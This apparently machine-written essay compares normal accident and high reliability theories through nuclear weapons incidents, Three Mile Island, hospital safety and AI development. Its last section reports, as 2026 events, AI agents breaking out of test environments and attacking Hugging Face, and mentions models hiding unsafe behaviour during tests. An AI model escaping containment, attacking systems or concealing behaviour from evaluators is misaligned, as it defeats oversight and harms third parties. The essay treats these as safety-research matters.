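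On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out on the bomber while it was circling at 35,000 feet with four thermonuclear weapons, each with a yield of up to 1.45 megatons, according to *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's Worst Nuclear Accidents* (2026). The fire started in foam cushions that a crew member had placed near a heating vent. The crew bailed out, and the aircraft crashed on the sea ice several miles from the base. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

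Sagan asked what SAC would have seen if the bomber had hit the base and one of its bombs had detonated. SAC would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, which had been sent to help prevent false alarms. Thule's sensors for detecting nuclear explosions would also have reported one. All three signals would have indicated a Soviet attack, so the crash could have caused an exceptionally convincing false alarm.

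This would have taken a good deal of bad luck, because the aircraft had to come down in the wrong place and designers had tried to make sure that a crash would not set off a nuclear explosion. Still, the aircraft did not need hydrogen bombs to monitor a radar station. It carried them because it also belonged to the force that SAC kept in the air ready for war. By combining the two jobs, SAC made the backup much more dangerous. The United States learned from the crash and ended these armed flights the next day, but several other nuclear-armed bombers had already crashed by then.

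### Why backups disappoint

The usual calculation shows why people like redundancy. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 demands, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands (1/1,000 × 1/1,000).

Now suppose that the safeguards share a switch, and that a fault in it disables both once in 10,000 demands. That adds 100 joint failures per million demands, for a total of about 101, which is about a hundred times the number originally calculated. A third safeguard that uses the same switch would hardly help, because the switch would still disable all three once in 10,000 demands.

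The second safeguard is still worth having, since the pair fails only about a tenth as often as one safeguard alone. But the one-in-a-million figure is credible only with good evidence that the failures are independent. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, argues that regulators rely on redundancy when they assess complex technologies, and that this leads to imperfect predictions. Having four engines, for example, offers little extra protection against something that stops every engine. On 24 June 1982, a Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over Indonesia and all four engines stopped. The crew restarted them after leaving the cloud.

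Backups can also make people bolder. The joints in the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets had two rubber seals, called O-rings. Haavik (2021) points out in *Debates and politics in safety science* that both seals depended on the weather and both failed during the 1986 launch. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) add in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the second seal had helped convince decision makers that the shuttle would survive a cold launch even if the first failed.

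In its arrangements for carrier landings, the Navy tried to keep checks independent. Sagan's cases show how easily an organization can mistakenly believe its checks are independent, though they do not show that such attempts are hopeless.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Test data and real warnings, which had been mixed up at Moorestown, were mixed up again on 9 November 1979. This should not have happened if organizations learn well from near misses. NORAD's screens showed a huge Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. Missile crews went on their highest alert, bomber crews prepared for takeoff, and the aircraft from which the president was supposed to command a nuclear war took off without him.

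Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was woken with the news and was about to call Carter when he learned that it was a false alarm, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. Satellites had not confirmed the attack. A technician had put a training tape with an attack scenario into a computer that NORAD was using for real warnings.

Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote a week later that such false alerts were not rare and that there was "a complacency about handling them that disturbs me". NORAD sensibly began moving its testing to a separate computer to address the immediate cause, but the next false alarms had a different cause.

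In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter about three incidents in two weeks. The first, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and the staff recognized it at once as an error. The second, on 3 June, lasted about thirty minutes. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. According to a briefing published by the National Security Archive, different command centers saw different numbers of missiles at different times, which strongly suggested an equipment fault.

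Investigators blamed a faulty computer chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent test messages to show that its communication lines were working. These messages had the same form as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, so a safety check had again led to a false warning of an attack.

After the alarm on 3 June, technicians changed the software to recognize a repeat. The error returned on 6 June and the software did not immediately catch it, but people reacted more calmly. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some bomber crews started their engines, but the president's command aircraft stayed where it was and there was no high-level conference to assess the threat. The military also changed its rules so that SAC would wait until NORAD expressed enough confidence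 in a warning or sensor data arrived directly.

The organization learned from its false alarms, but mainly about the fault that had just occurred. It was reasonable for Brown to call the situation "very serious" and for American officials to stress, in an official account in the National Security Archive's collection, that "nothing irreversible was done".

### Sagan's verdict

Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained this history much better than high reliability theory. According to Borrie, Sagan found that the American system for controlling nuclear weapons had all the characteristics normal accident theory predicted. He thought people who expect to manage these weapons safely forever should have to prove that they can, and should not point to "a perfect safety record that never really existed".

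Sagan also gave more weight to politics than Perrow did in his argument about complexity and coupling. Groups within an organization want different things, and safety is only one of them. Borrie gives an example from the 1970s, when the Air Force resisted adding safety devices to existing warheads because it preferred to spend the money on new weapons. People also try to avoid blame after an accident, so they may report it badly or not at all. Their superiors may prefer an account in which the system worked, and the organization then learns the wrong lesson or none.

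This account of why organizations fail to learn is convincing, but it does not quite fit Perrow's theory, because an organization can hide mistakes in a simple system as well as in a complex one. AT&T's missing circuits also look like the sort of avoidable mistake that led Perrow to exclude Bhopal from his normal accidents. Such evidence shows that even favored organizations fall short of the high reliability ideal, but not that an organization that met the ideal would still have accidents. The Vandenberg launch is better evidence for that, because the danger arose without anyone obviously neglecting their job.

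Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear weapons, but Sagan thought abolition unworkable because states could secretly rebuild them. Sagan instead favored better controls, fewer of the most dangerous kinds of weapon, and efforts to discourage other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

### The 1994 exchange

The *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published a debate about the book in 1994. In his contribution, "A Strawman Speaks Up", La Porte complained that Sagan had turned the group's research into a theory it had never proposed and then set that theory against Perrow's.

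La Porte had a good point about learning. Sagan's version of high reliability theory says that organizations can learn by trial and error. The Berkeley group had said that its organizations could not risk learning this way, and Bourrier notes that the researchers were reluctant to follow Wildavsky, who had emphasized trial and error. Sagan had also allowed for simulation, but a false alarm followed by a poor correction counts more against Wildavsky's view than against La Porte's.

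In his contribution to the journal, Perrow called the book "extraordinary" and said it had brought the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity". He agreed with Sagan that the two approaches were opposed. La Porte and Rochlin then again denied, in a rejoinder to Perrow, that they were offering a rival theory of accidents or promising that any organization could avoid failure forever.

In his reply, "Toward a Political Theory of Organizational Reliability", Sagan wanted research on both sides to pay more attention to power and conflicting interests, instead of treating an organization as a team with one goal. This was probably the most useful result of the exchange, because it suggested that researchers could investigate who gains and who loses when someone reports a problem.

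La Porte and Rochlin's defense works on the main dispute, but it leaves them with the modest claim that some organizations have done remarkably well so far. Sagan's archival evidence cannot refute that claim. But the claim gives little reassurance about keeping thousands of nuclear weapons for another century, which was Sagan's question.

### What near misses and a clean record can prove

No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Leveson and colleagues count this against Perrow, because his scheme suggests there should be many accidents with nuclear weapons. They also note that the near misses Sagan describes could show either how lucky the United States was or how robust its defenses were.

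In 1979 and 1980, officers compared the warnings with other sensors and held back. This check for false alarms worked, which is evidence for high reliability theory. At Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, a bomber broke up in the air and dropped two nuclear bombs. Five of the six safety devices on one of them failed, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. The sixth held, so in a sense redundancy worked, but the margin was too small to rely on again. At Thule, the design of the bombs helped prevent a nuclear explosion, but the radar station's survival depended more on where the aircraft happened to crash.

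The absence of a disaster may be only weak evidence of safety. Suppose there were ten serious false alarms, each with an independent 1 percent chance of leading to a nuclear launch. Even with alarms this dangerous, the chance of getting through all ten without a launch would be 0.99^10, or about 90 percent.

Nuclear weapons have existed for about 81 years with no accidental detonation. If accidents occur independently and the expected number of detonations per year is a constant *r*, the chance of seeing none in 81 years is e^(−81*r*). This chance is 5 percent when *r* ≈ 3/81, or about 3.7 percent a year. At 95 percent confidence, the record is therefore compatible with any rate from zero up to about 3.7 percent a year. At the highest of these rates, the chance of at least one accidental detonation in the next thirty years would be about 67 percent.

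That is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. The calculation assumes that every accidental detonation would have become known, which seems safe. It also assumes that the risk has stayed constant, but several more countries now have nuclear weapons, and the United States no longer keeps armed bombers in the air. If the present resembles only the 35 years since 1991, when the United States took its bombers off high alert, the same method allows a rate of up to 8.6 percent. Engineers who know how the weapons work may have good reasons to believe that the real figure is much smaller, but the clean record alone does not provide those reasons.

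## Later evidence and what organizations have drawn from the debate

Eight years after Sagan tested Perrow's theory against the safety record of nuclear weapons, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins reexamined Three Mile Island, the accident on which Perrow had based the theory.

### Was Three Mile Island a normal accident?

Hopkins (2001) argued in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* that it was not. He compared Perrow's theory with an alternative that explains disasters by management failures, especially failures to pass on information. He argued that the alternative fits a wide variety of disasters, while Perrow's theory fits relatively few, with Three Mile Island as the model case. If bad management also explains Three Mile Island, the accident is no longer good evidence for normal accident theory, even though it was the theory's best example.

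Much evidence supports this view. Staff had left known faults unrepaired, and Babcock & Wilcox had not passed on the warning its engineers gave after the incident at Davis-Besse. By Perrow's own account, the company's training department had assured those engineers that operators were already taught to leave the emergency cooling on, although the operators at Davis-Besse had just cut it back.

Perrow had already answered this kind of criticism by arguing that people can recognize most warnings only in retrospect. A small deviation looks trivial, an alarm may be false, and a rare accident seldom repeats itself, so people who ignore a warning are often right. He also did not think better communication would solve the problem. If everyone in the nuclear industry heard about every oddity at every plant, they would miss the important warnings among the rest. If organizations were more loosely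 linked, a warning could get lost between them.

Much of this disagreement is about what "nobody anticipated" means in the definition of a normal accident. Kelley and Michelson had anticipated how a leak could mislead the operators, but the people in the control room had not. If an accident is disqualified because one engineer anywhere in the industry anticipated it, Hopkins is right, but there may be hardly any normal accidents left, because in a large industry somebody has worried about almost every possible failure. If only the operators count, many badly managed accidents become normal.

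It would help to know how many equally specific warnings the industry ignored in the 1970s without harm, because Perrow's defense of the managers is good if there were hundreds and very weak if there were three or four. Hopkins seems to have the better argument about the memo. Perrow's case is stronger when applied to the operators' decisions on the morning of the accident.

Hopkins also thought that Perrow's theory grew out of a wish to take the blame off front-line operators, and that the management explanation does this equally well. It does, but it blames managers instead, whom Perrow also largely excused.

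In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply to Three Mile Island the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea that people gradually come to accept a practice that breaks safety norms because nothing terrible has happened yet. They argue that staff at the plant had got used to handling small faults with informal workarounds, which they did not report or analyze systematically. They call this explanation complementary to Perrow's theory, but it seems closer to Hopkins's, because a manager who looked for such workarounds could find and stop them.

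### Testing the theories

People can argue about whether a particular accident was normal partly because Perrow never said how to measure complexity or coupling. Leveson and colleagues, who approach safety from an engineering perspective, think this vagueness has misled both sides.

One criticism of Perrow's grid is that it deals only with how likely an accident is, while risk also depends on how bad the accident would be. Perrow attributed the safety of bakeries to their linear processes, but a bakery could have very complex interactions and still not explode, because it does not handle anything very dangerous. Comparisons between industries therefore have to specify the hazard.

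The grid also matches the accident record poorly. Commercial aircraft are in the most dangerous cell, yet they rarely crash. Perrow could reply that he predicted that accidents would happen eventually, not that they would be frequent, but this makes the prediction much less useful. Leveson and colleagues argue that he was wrong to class "manufacturing" as safer, citing oil refineries and chemical plants as dangerous examples. This criticism is less fair, because he had put chemical plants in the same cell as reactors.

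In a footnote to *Normal Accidents*, which Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow admits that he may have inferred a system's complexity and coupling from a rough idea of its accident rate. If air traffic control has few accidents, for example, one might assume that it is fairly simple and then look for evidence of that. He writes that there is "no way to avoid this possible circularity" and suggests testing the scheme on new systems with better data. The original cases cannot also serve as the test, because his ratings of them may already reflect their accident records.

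The remedy is to measure complexity before looking at accidents. Frederick Wolf did something like this in 2001, when he scored American refineries and petrochemical plants for complexity and compared the scores with their accidental releases of hazardous chemicals. The more complex plants had more releases. This supports Perrow better than any single disaster does, because it compares plants in one industry that face similar hazards. But a single leaking valve can cause a release, so the result does not show that unforeseen interactions caused the difference. It also cannot show that any plant's accidents were inevitable.

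The Berkeley group used air traffic control as an example of a complex, tightly coupled system that people run with very few accidents. Leveson and colleagues reply that its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled by dividing the sky into sectors, restricting how aircraft pass between them, reserving different airspace for different kinds of flying, and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. Dulac and colleagues conclude that its safety supports Perrow, who had never said that loosely coupled systems were doomed.

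They make a similar point about the other Berkeley cases. La Porte and Consolini had written that people in high reliability organizations know almost everything technical about what they are doing. If so, these systems are not interactively complex by Perrow's definition. The space shuttle is a better example of a system that people did not fully understand. According to Dulac and colleagues, it had more than 4,000 components, some with backups, whose failure could destroy it, and over 3,000 of these had waivers that let the shuttle fly with unresolved problems. The Berkeley findings may not help a manager much in running such a system.

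Leveson and colleagues also accuse both sides of confusing reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it does what its designers specified, but a system can be unsafe even when every component is reliable. The Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 after its legs unfolded during the descent and produced a brief false signal, as engineers knew they would. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines. No component had failed, but the designers had not considered how the legs and the software would affect each other.

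This is close to what Perrow feared, although his definition requires several failures and the lander had none. It is a bigger problem for high reliability theory, because a crew that performs every task perfectly can still have an accident if the tasks fit together badly. A system can also be safe without being reliable, as in the case of a chemical plant that never operates.

Local judgment has the same limitation. Deference to expertise doesn't help much if nobody on the spot has the relevant information. For example, a pilot who sees danger on the runway should abandon the landing, but at a busy airport this has brought aircraft close to others taking off from a crossing runway. The pilot cannot see the whole system, so the airport needs different procedures or runways.

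The engineers' main objection to Perrow's pessimism is that people can remove hazards without adding backups. They can replace a dangerous chemical with a harmless one, separate parts that do not need to interact, or shape connectors so that the wrong wire won't fit. They can also limit the damage from an accident without predicting its cause. As Dulac and colleagues note, a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing every way a ship might sink.

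This is a good answer to the claim that safety measures always add complexity, but how widely it applies depends on cost. The two papers, which share three authors, differ on this point. Dulac and colleagues say that simpler, decoupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, whereas Leveson and colleagues warn that such designs are often less efficient and may not do the job acceptably. Neither group measures how often each is true. Perrow wanted some dangerous systems redesigned to be simpler and more loosely coupled, so the remaining disagreement is about how many of them engineers can redesign at a price people will pay.

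### The nuclear record

In 1981 Perrow forecast about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents in five years, a period covering 400 reactor-years of operation, or one for every 25 reactor-years. He was roughly projecting the past rate forward, assuming that the industry would learn little from Three Mile Island.

No American core melted in those five years, but this does not refute a forecast that included near accidents, which did occur. In February 1983 the automatic shutdown system at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed twice in four days, and operators had to stop the reactor by hand. In June 1985 Davis-Besse lost all its feedwater for about twelve minutes, and a relief valve again failed to close properly. An operator soon shut a second valve behind it, a step that had taken more than two hours at Three Mile Island. Supporters of normal accident theory can cite the fact that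 the plant again came close to the same accident, and supporters of high reliability theory can cite its operators' better response.

Whether there were sixteen such events depends on the threshold for counting them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rates events by estimating how likely each was to lead to core damage. A low threshold gives dozens for these years, and a high one gives fewer than sixteen.

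This would be a weak test even with an agreed threshold. If events happened independently at the rate Perrow expected, the five-year total would fall between 9 and 24 about 95 percent of the time. An industry that had cut its accident rate by a third could easily have produced a total in that range.

The worst accidents happened in other countries. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators ran a badly planned test on a reactor with serious design flaws, and the reactor exploded. Leveson and colleagues point out that reactors of this design had a calculated mean time between failures of 10,000 years, which shows that such a figure can be a poor measure of safety. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power, a tsunami flooded the backup generators, and three cores melted.

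Thirty years earlier, in 1981, the sociologist Perrow had written that it was easy to imagine an earthquake or storm knocking out a plant's main and backup power together. He was right, but because he could so easily imagine such an accident, it is a poor example of an unforeseeable one.

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. If Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima each count as one accident, the rate is about one per 6,700 reactor-years. At that rate, 400 reactors would have an accident roughly every 17 years. Designs and regulation have changed, so the future rate may differ. Events have supported Perrow's expectation of further nuclear disasters better than his explanation of them, since he attributed the two worst, Chernobyl and Fukushima, to avoidable mistakes.

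### Hospitals

Hospitals have taken up high reliability ideas with some enthusiasm. *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) describes hospitals that adopted the five processes of mindfulness, hoping to reduce problems such as medication errors and staff injuries.

Michal Tamuz and Michael Harrison (2006), in *Improving Patient Safety in Hospitals*, applied both theories to five common safety practices. Both theories give reasons to doubt one of these practices, having a second person check a patient's medication. High reliability theory predicts that the check can become a routine that makes both people less alert, and normal accident theory predicts that each may rely on the other to find mistakes.

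Tamuz and Harrison applied normal accident theory to computerized ordering, in which doctors enter prescriptions directly into a computer. This prevents mistakes such as misread handwriting, but they warned that it also tightens the coupling between the doctor, the pharmacy and the ward, so that a rare error can spread quickly and be hard to contain. High reliability theory was more useful for team training adapted from aviation, which encourages people to defer to whoever knows most. They cautioned that such training depends on deeper changes in a hospital's culture. They relied on examples from earlier research and did not measure how much harm either theory would prevent.

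*High-Reliability Health Care* (Chassin and Loeb, 2013) offered a framework for judging how far a hospital had moved toward high reliability. Chassin and Loeb, both from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, wrote that no hospital or health system had yet achieved consistent excellence throughout.

Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, surveyed children's hospitals that were working together on safety. They examined whether hospitals that score well on such a scale harm fewer patients, and found no clear association between the overall high reliability score and serious harm. The odds ratio was 0.91 (95 percent confidence interval 0.78 to 1.05), where a figure below 1 means less harm at higher scores. Higher safety culture scores were associated with less serious harm, with an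 odds ratio of 0.63 (0.42 to 0.95).

The result for culture is encouraging, and the Berkeley project never made this kind of comparison. But the final analysis included only 25 of the 95 invited organizations, and the researchers tested several scores, so one positive result could be due to chance. Having fewer injuries may also lead people at a hospital to feel better about its culture. The overall result does not rule out a modest benefit, but a hospital that adopts the whole package should not assume it will work.

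Hospitals also have less freedom to avoid risk than peacetime aircraft carriers do, and mindfulness cannot change that. A carrier can usually delay a landing, but a doctor often has to choose between the risk of a treatment and the risk of withholding it. Leveson and colleagues observe that telling people to put safety first is not much help when every option is dangerous.

### AI developers

Computer scientists began applying this research to AI before the current generation of systems. Dietterich (2018) argued in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that in high-risk uses, the AI system and the people around it must together work as a high reliability organization. Where that is impossible, he thought nobody should deploy the system.

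Dietterich's example was face recognition. In 15 deployments, the South Wales police caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 percent of alarms were wrong. A team with time to check each alarm might handle that many errors, but an officer facing someone who may be armed could not, so he opposed putting the technology in body cameras. This is a sensible use of the Berkeley research, because he asks whether an organization can do what a technology requires before the organization adopts it.

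More recent work has focused on the companies that build AI. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) borrow safety engineering's distinction between components and systems. Developers can test whether a model scores well or refuses harmful requests, but these are properties of one component. In one of their cases, an American healthcare model used past spending to estimate how sick patients were. Less was spent on Black patients than on others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had worried about bias.

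Kroll and colleagues want companies to appoint senior safety staff, study near misses and reward habitual skeptics. Their evidence is a set of past disasters and AI failures chosen to illustrate each lesson. Their use of Perrow is slightly confusing. They cite him for the idea that failure is normal because designers did not foresee it, but they mainly argue that people usually knew about the hazards and did not act, which is much closer to Hopkins's view.

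Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are already drifting toward unsafe practices, as NASA did before the Challenger disaster. They say commercial pressure discourages caution, each uneventful release makes the next easier to approve, and safety staff's concerns may not reach the people who make decisions. They recommend safety teams that product managers cannot overrule and outside evaluators who do not depend on the developer for access.

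These proposals are reasonable, but the evidence for them is an analogy with three disasters. Unlike the Berkeley group, which had studied only successes, this paper covers only failures, and companies that avoided disaster may also have faced commercial pressure and grown used to success. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how such drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

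Others have adopted the habit of looking for trouble before it appears. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that outside auditors judge whether a company has a culture of actively searching for hidden faults, as well as whether it has safety policies. This would be better than checking paperwork alone, but auditors would need a way to tell whether a company is vigilant or has only learned to sound that way.

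Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, applies standards from fields such as aviation and nuclear power to research on whether AI systems behave as intended. He examined ten papers and found that none cited an independent check of its central claim. He coded the papers himself, and the sample was small enough that the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check extends to 27.8 percent. He also notes that an advanced model may hide unsafe behavior during a test, a difficulty that aviation and nuclear engineers largely do not face.

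In the summer of 2026, several AI models broke out of their test environments and attacked real computer systems. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Perrow's term to one of these incidents, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the FBI without knowing who was responsible. The commentary compares the incident with the Morris worm, a graduate student's program that disabled about a tenth of the internet in 1988 and led to the first national computer emergency response team. It concludes that accidents that people can study are useful, and that governments should build the capacity to respond to them before banning whole categories of experiment.

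The comparison to normal accidents is helpful, but it is doubtful that the label fits. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that applying Perrow to a particular AI system requires an account of the relevant interactions, and the commentary does not give one. The commentary mentions a growing list of earlier escapes, which suggests that people knew about the hazard. The Institute for Security and Technology's analysis of three such incidents is titled *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), which also suggests that the incidents were expected. The agents may still have combined several weaknesses in a way that nobody expected, but establishing that would take a detailed investigation.

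The Foundation for American Innovation also says Perrow did not consider that a society might decide to live with such accidents because redesigning the technology would cost more. But his division of technologies into those to restrict and those to tolerate allowed for that choice. The division also depended on how much harm an accident could do, so anyone using his theory to defend AI experiments has to say how bad the worst accident could be.
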